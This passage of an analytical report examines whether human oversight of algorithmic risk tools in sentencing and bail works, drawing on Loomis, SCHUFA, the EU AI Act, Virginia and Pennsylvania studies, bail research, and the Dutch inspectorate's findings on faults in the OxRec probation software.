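The participants were not judges, and they were deciding on bail rather than a sentence. A trained judge might make better use of the same warning, but a judge in Wisconsin may see it in report after report and so find it easy to skip. The experiment gives an assessor good reason not to count a written warning as a safeguard without evidence that it changes decisions in the court concerned.

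The question of weight also arises in European data protection law. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. In December 2023 the Court of Justice applied it to SCHUFA, a German company that scores people's creditworthiness (case C-634/21). A woman who had failed to get a loan asked SCHUFA about her score. The company outlined its method, withheld the weights as a trade secret, and argued that lenders made the decisions.

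The Court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court that referred the case had found that a poor score almost always led the lender to refuse a loan. If only the lender's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA could say that it had decided nothing, and the lender couldn't explain to applicants a score it hadn't calculated.

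This clearly resembles a probation officer's score. On this reasoning, the score can be the decision even when a person has the formal power to decide and signs the result. Whether it is depends on how much the score determines the person's choice in practice, which is hard to establish in sentencing. If judges refuse probation to nearly every defendant with a score of 10, they might be deferring to the tool, or they might seldom have granted probation to someone with twelve earlier arrests anyway.

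### What the reviewer must be able to do

Article 14 of the AI Act is the most detailed of these rules on the reviewer's abilities. The provider, usually the developer, must build a high-risk system so that the people who oversee it can:

- understand its capacities and limits well enough to monitor it and notice when something goes wrong;
- remain aware of automation bias;
- interpret the output correctly;
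- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- intervene in its operation or stop it.

Under Article 26, the deployer must give the oversight role to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. If the deployer controls the system's automatic logs, it must keep them for at least six months. It must also tell people when a high-risk system helps make decisions about them.

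Together these articles cover much of what a reviewer needs, but neither mentions time, unless "support" includes it, and neither requires the overseer to have information independent of the machine. A court could satisfy their wording with a well-trained judge who has four minutes per case and sees only the tool's summary of the file. The duty on automation bias is also modest because it concerns only awareness, and Engel and Grgić-Hlača's participants made the same decisions even after becoming more aware of the machine's limits.

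None of these high-risk duties applies yet. They were due to take effect in August 2026, but the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended the Act in July because technical standards and national enforcement bodies were running late. An independent guide, also titled *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), puts the delay for Annex III uses at 16 months, which moves the date to 2 December 2027. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) confirms that the amendments are in force.

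The same amendment weakened a training duty that already applied. Organisations that use AI previously had to ensure that their staff understood it sufficiently, but now they must take measures to help them develop that understanding. Until the end of 2027, this weaker duty is the closest thing in the Act to a requirement that a judge know how a sentencing tool works.

Legislators have moved the date once and could move it again, so an assessor should check the current text. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) marks the additions and deletions as of 30 July. The assessor should also check the transitional rules, because the 2024 text gave public authorities until August 2030 to make some systems already in service comply.

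Under the UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, a decision counts as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone judging this must consider, among other things, how far profiling produced the decision, and ministers can make regulations on what counts as meaningful. If a significant decision is solely automated, the person affected is generally entitled to information about it, a chance to make representations, human intervention and a way to contest the result. Similar provisions apply to the police and other criminal justice bodies.

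"Meaningful" is vaguer than Article 14's list, but it concerns what the person did in the case rather than what the system allowed them to do. It would be hard to call a probation officer's involvement meaningful if they approved forty scores in an hour without opening a file, even if they had every ability Article 14 lists, including the power to change a score.

### What follows if nobody does it

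Loomis did not get a new sentence. At a hearing after the sentencing, the trial judge explained that he had used COMPAS to corroborate his own findings, and that the sentence "would have been exactly the same" without it. The Supreme Court of Wisconsin accepted this and concluded that the judge had given the score little or no weight. He had not seen most of the new warnings when he passed sentence, but the court did not think this mattered, because the warnings were meant to stop judges from giving the scores too much weight.

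The judge may well have been right that the score made no difference. Loomis's lawyer did not argue that the other factors were too weak to support the sentence. But the judge's statement is weak evidence of independent review. He made it after seeing the score, while defending a sentence he had already imposed, and people affected by anchoring usually don't notice it. A defendant in Wisconsin must prove by clear and convincing evidence that a judge relied on an improper factor. It is hard to see how any defendant could do so against a judge who cites the score, lists other reasons and later denies that the score made a difference.

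Abrahamson would have gone further and required a judge who considers a risk score to discuss its relevance, strengths and weaknesses on the record. An appeal court could then see whether the judge understood the score, though the discussion would not prove what the judge would have done without it.

European data rules give a defendant less help than *SCHUFA* might suggest, because the GDPR does not cover criminal justice authorities when they prosecute offences or carry out sentences. A 2016 directive covers that work, and its Article 11 also prohibits solely automated decisions that seriously affect people, unless a law authorises them with safeguards that include a right to human intervention. The wording is similar enough to the GDPR's that *SCHUFA*'s reasoning might apply, but the Court did not decide that point.

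Data protection rules can still bind a court deciding a case, but regulators are not allowed to supervise it, in order to protect judicial independence. UK law has the same limit. The directive also allows national procedural law to govern a defendant's data rights in a criminal file. A defendant in France or Poland who suspects that a score decided the case would therefore normally have to raise this with the sentencing court or on appeal. Regulators have more freedom to supervise a probation service because it is not a court, so a complaint about how a probation officer produced and used the score may have a better chance than one about how the judge read it.

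The AI Act has a similar gap. Its enforcement authorities may not interfere with judicial authorities acting in their judicial capacity, and each member state decides to what extent its public bodies can be fined. People will have a right to an explanation of the role a high-risk system played in certain decisions about them. But the Act has no rule that invalidates a sentence because nobody properly oversaw the tool, so that would depend on national law. Consequences can be more direct when a judge drafts with AI, and an appeal court in Esquel, Argentina, annulled a conviction in one such case. Colombia's Constitutional Court and Spain's judicial council have both issued rules on judges' use of AI.

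China's rules put responsibility on the judge. Opinions issued by the Supreme People's Court in December 2022 say that judges must always make the rulings and that AI cannot replace them (Cao, 2022, *AI assistance to boost efficiency of judicial sector*). They also let users decline AI assistance or stop using it at any time. The court's president, Zhang Jun, repeated the position in his annual report to the legislature in March 2026, saying that AI must keep an "assistive" role and that only judges can bear judicial responsibility (Caixin, 2026, *Two Sessions*).

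This gives a judge a reason to be careful, because nobody can blame the software. But it doesn't give the judge more time or information, and other parts of the same policy could discourage judges from disagreeing with the software. The 2022 opinions allow courts to use AI results as a reference in supervising judicial work, and urge them to learn to detect irregularities in case handling automatically. Zhu and Finder (2026), in *2026 Supreme People's Court Work Report, Part II*, note that the report that confirmed judges' sole responsibility also promoted a single platform for supervising every case from start to finish. A judge who is personally responsible for a sentence, and whose superiors can see that it differs from the prediction, might well decide that following the prediction is safer.

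### Signature, power to override, and proof of review

The rules differ most in what they require beyond a human name on the decision.

| Rule | Human must issue the decision | Human must be able to override | Evidence of actual review |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Loomis* (Wisconsin) | Yes | Yes, since the score cannot be determinative | In part: the judge must state other factors that support the sentence |
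| AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 (EU) | Not stated in these articles | Yes, from December 2027 | No: logs may show that someone used the system, but not that they checked it |
| *SCHUFA* on GDPR Article 22 (EU) | A signature is not enough | Power on paper is not enough | In effect yes: the test is how strongly the person draws on the score |
| "Meaningful human involvement" (UK) | A signature is not enough | Not stated, but hard to be meaningful without it | In effect yes, although the regulator cannot enforce it against a court acting judicially |
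| Supreme People's Court opinions (China) | Yes | Yes, since the output is only a reference | No |

The two data protection rules come closest to requiring actual review, but they are also the hardest to enforce against a sentencing judge. *Loomis* applies directly in the courtroom, but a judge can satisfy it by writing reasons after seeing the score. In most places, an assessor who finds that a court complies with every applicable rule has established little more than nominal oversight.

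## Measuring how often judges depart from a recommendation, and whether it helps

Legal compliance proves little about what judges actually do, so an assessor has to look at their decisions. The easiest figure to obtain is the override rate, the share of cases in which judges depart from the recommendation. A court can't treat a rate of 30% as proof of independent judgment, because it might come from judges who consider each recommendation and reach their own view, but it could also come from judges who never look at the recommendation.

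### Computing an override rate

The calculation is a simple division of departures by recommendations. Most of the work lies in deciding what to count.

A departure from a yes-or-no recommendation, such as whether to keep someone out of prison, is obvious. When the recommendation is a number of months, the assessor has to decide beforehand how large a difference counts as a departure, because a judge who imposes 35 months instead of 36 hasn't meaningfully disagreed. The assessor also needs separate rates for departures toward leniency and toward severity. A single rate wouldn't show, for example, that a court accepts every recommendation of prison but rejects half the recommendations of probation.

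Missing cases can also distort the override rate. Stevenson and Doleac (2019), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, studied the risk assessment tool that Virginia's courts use for nonviolent offenders, and found a completed assessment in only about 70% of the cases that seemed eligible. Gaps in the data explain part of the shortfall, but the state's sentencing commission also told them that staff were less likely to complete an assessment when the prosecutor had already negotiated a fixed sentence. An override rate based on completed forms leaves out people who ignored the tool by never running it.

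The assessor also needs to know how often judges would agree with the tool without seeing its output. Suppose a tool recommends release for 80% of defendants, and judges also release 80%, independently of the tool's recommendations. Their decisions will still match the recommendations in 68% of cases (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2). One way to measure this baseline is to run the tool for a few months without showing anyone the results. If agreement is no higher once judges can see the output, the tool probably isn't influencing them much.

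### When overrides improve the result

Suppose a tool makes yes-or-no recommendations, a share *e* of them wrong. The reviewer has a catch rate *c* and a false-override rate *f*. Then

share right after review = (1 − e)(1 − f) + ec

The first term is the share of recommendations that are right and that the reviewer leaves alone, and the second is the share that are wrong and that the reviewer corrects. Without review, the share right would be 1 − e. Review therefore helps only if ec is greater than (1 − e)f, that is, if the reviewer corrects more errors than they introduce.

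The table applies this to 1,000 recommendations, of which 100 are wrong.

| Reviewer | Wrong ones corrected | Right ones spoiled | Override rate | Right after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never overrides | 0 | 0 | 0% | 90% |
| Overrides 30% at random | 30 | 270 | 30% | 66% |
| Overrides selectively and well | 60 | 40 | 10% | 92% |
| Overrides selectively but badly | 40 | 60 | 10% | 88% |

The reviewer who overrides at random looks the most independent but does by far the most damage. The last two reviewers have the same override rate but different results, as Reviewers A and B did earlier. When 90% of the recommendations are right, a reviewer who overrides 10% of them can end up with anywhere from 80% right, if every override spoils a good recommendation, to 100% right, if every override corrects a bad one.

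For yes-or-no recommendations, review helps when more than half of the overrides are correct. An assessor can therefore check whether review does more good than harm by examining only a sample of overridden cases. Estimating the catch rate takes more work, because the errors the judge missed are among the cases where the judge and the tool agreed.

The formula also implies that a more accurate tool is harder to improve on. For review to help, the catch rate must be more than nine times the false-override rate when 10% of recommendations are wrong, but only a little over twice when 30% are wrong. If a court replaces a poor tool with a good one and its reviewers keep the same habits, their review could start to add more errors than it removes.

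These comparisons treat every error as equally bad. A court might think that jailing someone needlessly is worse than releasing someone who goes on to shoplift, or the reverse. It would then have to weight the errors before comparing judges' decisions with the recommendations, and choosing the weights is a moral judgment that data can't settle.

### Why sentences often have no agreed right answer

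To use the formula, somebody has to decide which recommendations were wrong. This is occasionally easy, such as when the tool counted another person's conviction or recommended a term above the legal maximum. But suppose it recommends prison for a 19-year-old who sold drugs, largely because young people reoffend more often. One judge imposes prison to protect the public, while another chooses probation because a teenager is less blameworthy than an adult. Both sentences may be lawful, and experienced judges would disagree about which is better.

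Waiting to see whether the 19-year-old reoffends doesn't resolve the disagreement, because it tests the prediction, not the sentence. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi point out that judges usually consider retribution and deterrence as well as risk, so nobody can infer a judge's prediction from the sentence. The second judge may agree with the tool that the defendant is likely to reoffend.

The available substitutes all measure something narrower. Acceptance by a judge, as in the Shanghai figures, is no use for assessing that judge's own performance. A panel of judges could review a sample of files, but its majority view would still be only an opinion. Most researchers have instead asked whether a tool changed the number of people in prison or the amount of reoffending, and which defendants gained or lost.

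### Virginia: an advisory tick in a box

Virginia provides the most thorough evidence on sentencing. In 1994 the state abolished parole and lengthened sentences for violent crime. To free prison beds, it also set a goal of diverting 25% of nonviolent offenders from prison or jail. A new sentencing commission designed a tool to identify those least likely to reoffend. After a pilot in six judicial circuits, the commission launched a revised tool statewide in July 2002. Courts used that version until 2013, when another revision dropped socioeconomic factors such as employment.

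The commission developed the 2002 tool, a weighted sum, from the records of 1,500 nonviolent offenders. It was meant to predict whether an offender would be convicted of a new felony within three years of returning to the community. Being under 30 added 13 points to the score, while five or more earlier adult incarcerations added only nine.

Courts applied it to people convicted of drug, larceny or fraud offences who had no violent convictions and for whom the ordinary guidelines recommended jail or prison. A probation officer or prosecutor completed the worksheet. If the score fell below a cutoff, the cover sheet had a tick beside "Recommended for Alternative Punishment", directly under the guideline range. The judge could find the score itself on the pages that followed. Diversion could mean a shorter term in a local jail for someone facing prison, and it meant probation or another community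 sentence for someone facing jail.

Judges could follow or ignore the ticked recommendation. Virginia requires written reasons for a sentence outside the guidelines, but judges counted as complying whether they diverted a low-risk defendant or imposed the usual prison term. The rule therefore produced no record of why judges rejected a recommendation.

Stevenson and Doleac compared defendants just below the cutoff with those just above it, because their scores were almost the same. Comparing everyone who had the tick with everyone who didn't would prove little, since the two groups differed in age and criminal history. Defendants just above the cutoff, who had no tick, were 6 percentage points more likely to go to jail or prison, and their sentences were about 23% longer. So the tick influenced sentences. Some of that influence must have come through prosecutors, because roughly 88% of felony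 convictions came from guilty pleas and the assessment was available during plea negotiations.

Even so, judges followed the recommendation to divert in only 44% of cases and overrode it in the other 56%. They also diverted 16% of defendants without the tick.

To estimate the overall effect, the researchers took the change in sentences for eligible defendants after July 2002 and subtracted the change for ineligible defendants over the same period. This removes the effect of anything that changed sentencing for everyone. They found no net change in how many eligible defendants went to jail or prison, or for how long. Judges were more lenient with low scorers but harsher with high scorers, evidently because they treated the absence of a tick as a signal too.

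In the main estimate, new felony convictions within three years rose by about one percentage point, even though shifting incarceration from low scorers to high scorers should at least have reduced reoffending. Most of the alternative calculations showed no significant change. The published version of the study, *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2024), also reports no detectable gain in public safety or fall in incarceration.

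In 2001, courts adopted a separate tool for sex offenders. It could only raise the top of the guideline range, yet people convicted of rape became 5 percentage points less likely to go to prison or jail, and their sentences fell by about 24%. Several judges told the researchers that a low score would help them defend a lenient sentence if the person committed another crime. That seems a plausible explanation, though the data can't confirm it. An override rate would not have shown the change, because a low score came with no recommendation for judges to override.

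### Who received leniency

Stevenson and Doleac (2023, *Online Appendix*) compared sentences for people with the same risk score and guideline recommendation, adjusting for the judge and for a second risk estimate of their own. Defendants under 23 received sentences about 23% shorter than older defendants did. Women's sentences were about 12% shorter than men's. Married defendants and unemployed defendants also received slightly shorter sentences. Black defendants received sentences about 13% longer than others with the same score.

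The clearest pattern is leniency toward young people, which directly opposes the tool's treatment of age. Youth raises a risk score because young people reoffend more, but courts have long treated it as a reason for a lighter sentence because they regard young people as more impulsive and less culpable. A judge who diverts a high-scoring 20-year-old is probably weighing culpability rather than misjudging risk.

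To measure the effect of this discretion, the researchers simulated sentencing in Virginia as if every judge had followed the tool. In the 2019 version, every low-risk defendant avoided jail and everyone else received a sentence predicted only from the score and the guidelines. For defendants under 23, the likelihood of incarceration would have risen by 15 percentage points relative to older defendants, compared with an actual rise of 4 points after the tool was introduced. Their sentences would have lengthened by about half in relative terms (the paper gives both 45% and 53%), compared with an actual 12%.

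The published article concludes that strict adherence would have reduced incarceration overall but lengthened sentences for the young. The size of the reduction depends heavily on what adherence means, since "alternative punishment" might mean no time in custody or a year in jail instead of three in prison. The appendix reports four versions, in which the effect on the likelihood of incarceration ranges from a fall of 19 percentage points to a rise of nearly 5. The rise occurs when every higher-risk defendant gets the average sentence for similar people, presumably because even a few prison terms raise that average above zero, which puts everyone in custody. All four versions shorten the average sentence. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi add, from the same study, that full adherence would have slightly increased reoffending.

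The findings on race are less settled. Statewide, Stevenson and Doleac found no sign that the tool changed the gap between Black and white defendants' sentences, although they couldn't rule out an increase of up to about 12%. In the courts that responded most strongly to the tool's recommendations, Black defendants' sentences rose by about 17% relative to white defendants'. Part of this rise came from Black defendants' higher risk scores, and the rest came from judges being more lenient toward white defendants with high scores than toward Black defendants with the same scores. Stevenson and Doleac treated the result as only a warning sign, because judges who respond to a tool may differ from their colleagues in other ways.

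### Why judges set recommendations aside

In Virginia, the tick's influence faded quickly. The gap in sentences at the cutoff was largest in the first two years, and in most later periods it was statistically indistinguishable from zero. The share of low-risk defendants who received a diversion fell from 45–50% in the early years to 35–40% by 2017. Judges may have forgotten their training or decided that the tick added no new information, so the rising override rate alone doesn't show that they were growing more independent.

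In a statewide survey of judges by Garrett and Monahan, cited by Stevenson and Doleac, only about half said they always or almost always considered the results of the nonviolent assessment, and 38% said they relied mainly on their own experience. One judge dismissed the assessment with the remark, "I also don't go to psychics." In 2016, some judges diverted as few as 7% of their low-risk defendants, and others as many as 85%.

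The survey also found a reason for overriding the tool that is unrelated to trust in algorithms. About seven in ten judges said that their area had too few alternatives to prison, such as drug or mental health treatment. One complained of a thirteen-week wait for a first mental health interview. Judges used alternatives more often where more treatment was available. A judge who agrees that a defendant is low-risk but has nowhere to send them will still be counted as overriding the tool, and training will not change that.

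Most judges in Pennsylvania seem not to have reached the point of disagreeing with a recommendation. The state introduced its Sentence Risk Assessment Instrument in July 2020, after a decade of development and over a hundred mostly hostile public comments. The tool adds up points for age, sex, criminal record and offence to give a score between 0 and 18, but its designers responded to the criticism by hiding the score from judges. The form shows only "Additional Information", a suggestion to order a presentence report, for low- and high-risk defendants, and "NA" for everyone in between.

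For *Ghosting the Machine*, Pruss (2023) interviewed 15 of the state's criminal court judges. Only two regularly consulted the tool, and neither could recall a case in which it had affected the decision to order a report. Several didn't know where on the form to look, and one refused to believe the tool was in use in their county. Most had settled habits about ordering reports and saw no reason to change them. In some counties, a report told them little they couldn't learn by asking the defendant, and getting one could take 60 days or more, which the defendant might spend in jail.

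Fifteen judges is a small sample, and only 17% of those approached took part. But Pruss thinks the volunteers probably knew more about risk tools than their colleagues, which would make their indifference more telling. The sentencing commission's own figures also suggest indifference, as they show no corresponding change in how often judges ordered reports.

An override rate for Pennsylvania would be close to meaningless. Even if neither had looked at the tool, a judge who orders a report after every trial would appear to follow every recommendation to order one, and a judge who almost never orders one would appear to reject nearly all of them. Before interpreting any override rate, it is worth asking a few judges to point to the recommendation on the form.

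### The outcomes nobody observes

Even a narrow test of whether judges or the tool better identify who will reoffend relies on incomplete evidence, because nobody can observe what a jailed person would have done if released.

| Tool recommends | Judge decides | What the records can show |
|---|---|---|
| Release | Release | Whether the person reoffended |
| Release | Jail (an override) | Not what the person would have done if free |
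| Jail | Release (an override) | Whether the person reoffended |
| Jail | Jail | Not what the person would have done if free |

Researchers can therefore check lenient overrides but not severe ones. This limits what they can learn from Virginia, where judges rejected 56% of the recommendations to divert. When a rejection led to custody, nobody can know whether that person would have reoffended on probation. Most prisoners are eventually released, but their conduct then doesn't answer the question, because they are older and prison may have changed their prospects.

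Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that Stevenson and Doleac simulated reoffending under strict adherence by assuming that jailed people would have reoffended as often as released people with the same score, and that they acknowledged this limitation. The assumption fails if judges noticed something that the score omits. If a judge jails a defendant who threatened a witness and releases one who didn't, the two may have identical scores but very different chances of reoffending. Assuming that their chances are equal makes a well-informed decision look arbitrary.

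A better solution is to study courts that assign cases to judges by lot, where strict and lenient judges receive similar defendants. Some of the people a lenient judge released will resemble people a strict judge jailed, and their behaviour shows roughly what the jailed defendants would have done if released. For defendants whom even the most lenient judge would jail, researchers have to try a range of assumptions.

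Even the visible outcomes measure reoffending imperfectly, because many crimes go unreported and a rearrest depends partly on how heavily the police patrol a neighbourhood. A tool that learned from arrest records may seem to outperform a judge partly because the test uses the same kind of records.

### What bail decisions add

The most careful comparisons of judges and tools examine pretrial release decisions, and there are almost no sentencing studies of this quality. In many American courts, a bail judge may consider only whether the defendant will flee or commit a crime, so there is more agreement about what a good decision would be. This makes the evidence easier to interpret, but it leaves out considerations, such as culpability, that explain many overrides at sentencing.

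Kleinberg and colleagues (2018) used random assignment to compare bail judges with a machine-learning model. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that the judges in this study released defendants with a predicted risk of 75% almost as often as those with a risk of 48%. Stricter judges jailed additional people from across the whole range of risk rather than concentrating on the most dangerous defendants. Kleinberg and colleagues estimated that following the model could either cut crime by up to 24.7% with no more people in jail or cut the number in jail by up to 41.9% with no more crime. They measured crime mainly as failure to appear in court.

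The figures come from a simulation in which the model replaces the judge. Courts have almost never adopted that arrangement, and Virginia's experience shows that little of such a gain may remain when judges are free to ignore the advice.

The first randomised field trial of a risk assessment tool in court took place in Dane County, Wisconsin. Judges received the results of the Public Safety Assessment in a randomly chosen subset of 1,891 cases. When they had the results, they followed the recommendation about 70% of the time. But their error rates in predicting new offences did not differ significantly from those in cases without the tool, and this held for men and women and across racial groups.

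A null result from a trial of this size makes a large benefit unlikely but doesn't exclude a small one. Another finding from the same data helps to explain the result: the tool's recommendations alone were wrong more often than the decisions judges made without it, mainly because the tool recommended cash bail unnecessarily. If the judges were as accurate with the tool as without it, their departures from its advice must have corrected more errors than they introduced. Oversight worked in that sense, but the court would have done about as well without the tool. The formula given earlier can't show this because it compares reviewed output with unreviewed output and leaves out the judge working alone.

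Averages like these can hide large differences between judges. Angelova and colleagues (2025) studied 62 bail judges and found that some did better than the algorithm when they overrode it. According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, the researchers then looked for what these judges knew by examining details in case reports that the algorithm didn't have. The more successful judges were less likely to release defendants whose cases involved aggravating circumstances or a violent charge against an adult. The less successful ones were more likely to jail people with an out-of-state address, which is a poor predictor of misconduct before trial.

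Both groups used information the tool lacked, but only one group chose information that mattered. The sample is small, so the finding is better treated as a hypothesis than as a profile of a good judge. Still, it suggests that a court could link each judge's overrides to later outcomes and show judges which of their reasons for departing have held up.

### Wasted accuracy or better judgment

Some researchers and reformers think that most of a tool's benefit is lost when judges can depart from its recommendations, and the bail research gives them good grounds. In the study by Kleinberg and colleagues, a model trained only to imitate the judges' usual decisions did better at reducing crime than the judges did, presumably because it applied their habits without their inconsistency. A separate analysis of the same data estimated that at least 20% of judges make systematic mistakes in predicting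 misconduct. In Virginia, Stevenson and Doleac found no link between judges' departures from the tool and the researchers' alternative estimate of each defendant's risk. If judges had been spotting dangerous people whom the tool missed, there might have been a link.

That last test is weaker than it looks, though, because the alternative estimate drew on recorded facts such as age and criminal history and couldn't reflect anything a judge learned from testimony or from watching the defendant. Defenders of discretion can also reply that the tool wasn't accurate enough for judges to lose much by departing from it. Stevenson and Doleac put the Virginia tool's AUC at 0.579, not far above the 0.5 of a coin toss. Their own machine-learning model reached only 0.591, even with many more inputs and a test that favoured it. The tool covers low-level offenders who are fairly similar to one another,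 which makes them harder to rank, but they are the people judges use it to assess.

The strongest argument for discretion is that sentencing judges may lawfully consider more than risk. If judges are lenient with a 20-year-old because the law treats youth as a mitigating factor, it is misleading to count the decision as a failure to use the tool properly. The tool's designers weighted youth to predict risk and left judges to weigh the other considerations.

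This defence doesn't cover everything the judges did. No lawful aim of sentencing justifies giving Black defendants longer sentences than others with the same score and guideline recommendation. Sentencing aims also don't explain a diversion rate of 7% in one courtroom and 85% in another, although differences in caseload and treatment places may account for some of that. In Virginia, then, respect for other aims seems to explain the leniency toward the young, while the racial gap looks much more like bias, so a court would be wrong to defend or attack judicial discretion as a whole.

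To separate the two, a court needs to know why judges depart. A short list of reasons on the sentencing form would be enough to begin with: the score rests on a wrong fact, the judge has relevant information that the tool lacks, another aim of sentencing outweighs risk, or no suitable programme is available. Judges may resist even this. Two-thirds of those in the Virginia survey opposed having to give written reasons for refusing to divert a low-risk defendant, and some said it would slow down a crowded docket. Still, about six in ten expected such a rule to lead to more diversions. Like the judge's later explanation in *Loomis*, the answers would not be proof, but a court could check whether judges cite information the tool lacks more often when the defendant is Black.

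The most recent synthesis, a 2026 review by Dyevre and Shahvaroughi of work published mainly between 2010 and 2025, concludes that risk tools have so far had at most modest effects on bail and sentencing decisions. An earlier meta-analysis of 22 studies, which the review cites, linked the tools to less incarceration and slightly less reoffending, but more than half of those studies had a serious risk of bias. Effects in laboratory experiments are also modest. In one, participants changed their predictions in only 7% of cases after seeing an algorithm's advice. Nearly all the field evidence is on American risk scores, including tools designed over twenty years ago, and it may not apply to a system that recommends a number of months.

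The review bases its finding of no general over-reliance on high override rates and declining use in Virginia. The finding is reasonable as a claim about averages, since judges who reject half of a tool's recommendations are clearly not obeying it blindly. But the same judges could reject sound recommendations because they dislike prison or leniency, and still accept one based on another person's criminal record. To find out whether judges would notice such an error, researchers need cases in which they already know the recommendation is wrong.

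## Testing whether reviewers catch the machine's errors

The Dutch probation service accidentally produced many such cases. The OxRec software it introduced in 2018 contained faults that distorted the risk estimates, and nobody noticed for years. The country's justice inspectorate (Inspectie Justitie en Veiligheid) found the faults in 2025 by examining the source code. It published its report, *Risicovol algoritmegebruik*, on 12 February 2026, and the service stopped using the tool the same day.

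### OxRec's place in probation advice

When a Dutch prosecutor or court asks for advice on a suspect or offender, a probation officer interviews the person, speaks to people around them and collects records. The officer then works through a structured questionnaire on nine subjects, including criminal history, housing, money and addiction. The report estimates the chance of reoffending and proposes conditions that might reduce it, such as treatment or a ban on entering a certain area.

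Near the end of this work, the officer enters thirteen characteristics into OxRec, which returns a risk category and the percentage chance that the person will reoffend within one year and within two. For reoffending of any kind, a chance below 30% is low, 30 to 50% is medium, and anything higher is high. Violent reoffending has its own percentages and lower cutoffs. Immediately after showing the result, the software prompts the officer for their own final judgement.

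Officers had to complete OxRec in every advice case, and the program automatically copied the percentage and category into the report. They used it more than 43,500 times a year in 2023 and 2024. Judges therefore received both the score and an officer's advice that took it into account. The inspectors found 97 published judgments that mentioned an OxRec estimate, though Dutch courts publish only some of their judgments.

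### Three faults in the software

The most serious fault was that the software swapped OxRec's two formulas, using the one for prisoners on people who were not in prison and vice versa. It therefore rated prisoners as less likely to reoffend than the developers' method implied, and everyone else as more likely.

The software also treated prisoners held for less than six months as if they had not been in prison. The two faults happened to cancel out for these people, because the program put them in the wrong group and then gave that group the prisoners' formula. Fixing only the swapped formulas would have created a new error for short-term prisoners. Inspectie Justitie en Veiligheid recommends verifying the software again after every change, which could catch such an error.

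The third fault was a wrong number in the calculation for general reoffending. Drug misuse should have added 0.571 to the score, but the software added 0.512, so it underestimated the risk for people who misused drugs. The code and its version history showed that all three faults dated from the tool's introduction.

Two decisions about the tool's design caused further errors. The developers' original model counted serious mental illness, such as psychosis, but the Dutch version had no place to enter it and assumed that nobody had such an illness. To avoid discriminating, the service also left out migration background and instead gave every person 30.75% of the weight for a migrant background, because 30.75% of the Swedish prisoners in the original data had one. This can work for estimating a population's average risk, but it gives the wrong figure for nearly any individual.

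### How often the category was wrong

To measure the combined effect, the inspectors listed all of the more than 2.9 million possible combinations of answers. They calculated the risk for each combination twice, once as the developers intended and once as the Dutch software did it.

| | Right category | Category too low | Category too high |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reoffending | 78.8% | 14.4% | 6.7% |
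| Violent reoffending | 94.2% | 4.2% | 1.7% |

For general reoffending, the software underestimated the risk in 75% of combinations, by 4.9 percentage points on average. When it overestimated the risk, the average error was 6.2 points. Some errors in both directions exceeded 15 points.

"Right" here means only that the category matched the developers' method. That method had limited predictive power in the Netherlands, where its AUC was 0.68, compared with 0.75 in the Swedish data. So an officer who overrode a "right" category could still have made the better prediction.

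The inspectorate's press release, *Risky use of algorithms by probation services* (Inspectie Justitie en Veiligheid, 2026), reports an incorrect risk assessment in about a quarter of recommendations. This figure may combine the two kinds of risk, since between 21% and 27% of combinations must have at least one wrong category. But it is a share of possible combinations rather than of actual recommendations. Half of the combinations describe women, for instance, although most defendants are men. Nobody has published the share of real reports with a wrong category, which could be well above or below a quarter.

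### What officers did with the score

Officers' final judgement matched OxRec's result in 78% of cases. With 43,500 uses a year, officers departed from the result about 9,600 times annually, so they felt able to disagree. Inspectie Justitie en Veiligheid notes that these figures don't show whether officers would have judged differently without the tool.

Other evidence suggests that the score had considerable influence. In a 2021 evaluation cited by the inspectors, Van den Berg and colleagues found that the OxRec score and criminal history affected the final judgement most, though they did not consider the score decisive. For violent reoffending, the score was the most important factor. The inspectors also interviewed five officers, who said that OxRec counted as much as their own assessment, left them with less to think through and justify, and could settle a doubtful case. Some added that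 they still had to give full reasons and could depart from the score. Five interviews can't show how common these views were.

The service told officers in its training material that OxRec only supported their judgement, but told them in a training podcast that their judgement was as reliable as tossing a coin. If an officer thought the risk was medium but the tool rated it low, the podcast suggested checking whether the percentage was a point or two from the next category and adjusting the professional judgement accordingly. The software's average error was about five points for general reoffending, so a margin of one or two points gave the officer very little information.

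Officers could have corrected some of the errors if they had known about them. For example, an officer who knew that the program ignored psychosis could have raised the estimate after interviewing a man with the illness. But the inspectors found that the service did not explain OxRec well enough for officers to recognise when it was less reliable. Even a well-trained officer who read the whole file had no obvious way to discover the swap, because the screen did not show how much each answer added to the score.

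### Why successive reviewers can miss the same fault

Many people besides the officers had a chance to question OxRec. Prosecutors and judges read the scores. In 2020 the law professor Gijs van Dijck argued that one input, a score for the person's neighbourhood, could lead to ethnic profiling, and the responsible minister answered questions about this in parliament. The developers had tested their method on the records of 15,401 Dutch people. None of this revealed the swap. Van Dijck and the minister disagreed about what the formula should contain, and the developers ran their test before the service started using its own software.

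Extra reviewers help most when they miss different errors. If three reviewers each independently miss half of all errors, 12.5% (0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5) get past all three. This calculation holds only if the errors one reviewer misses are no harder for the others to catch than the rest.

Now suppose that 40% of the errors are inside a formula that none of the three reviewers can see, and that each reviewer misses one in six of the rest. Each still misses half of all errors (0.4 + 0.6 × 1/6 = 0.5), but about 40% now get past all three, because the second and third reviewers can't find the hidden errors either. If every error is hidden in this way, nearly all get through, however many people sign the report.

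Reviewers can also weaken one another's checks. A judge may assume that the officer verified the score, while the officer assumes that the software department did. A figure that anchors the first reviewer can also anchor the next, as with the prosecutors' proposals in Shanghai.

A more independent check needs different information. Here, three fairly cheap ones might have exposed the swap:

- Someone could have entered a few invented people, calculated their risk by hand from the published formulas, and compared the results. OxRec's formulas and weights are public.
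- The service could have compared predictions with later reoffending, separately for prisoners and everyone else. If the tool gave 1,000 people outside prison a 40% chance of reoffending and only 330 did so, something was probably wrong.
- An analyst could have looked at the direction of officers' departures. If officers often raised the estimate for prisoners and lowered it for others, they may have been noticing a pattern that none of them could see in a single case.

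According to Inspectie Justitie en Veiligheid, the service had too few software tests to find the faults and did not revalidate the tool periodically.

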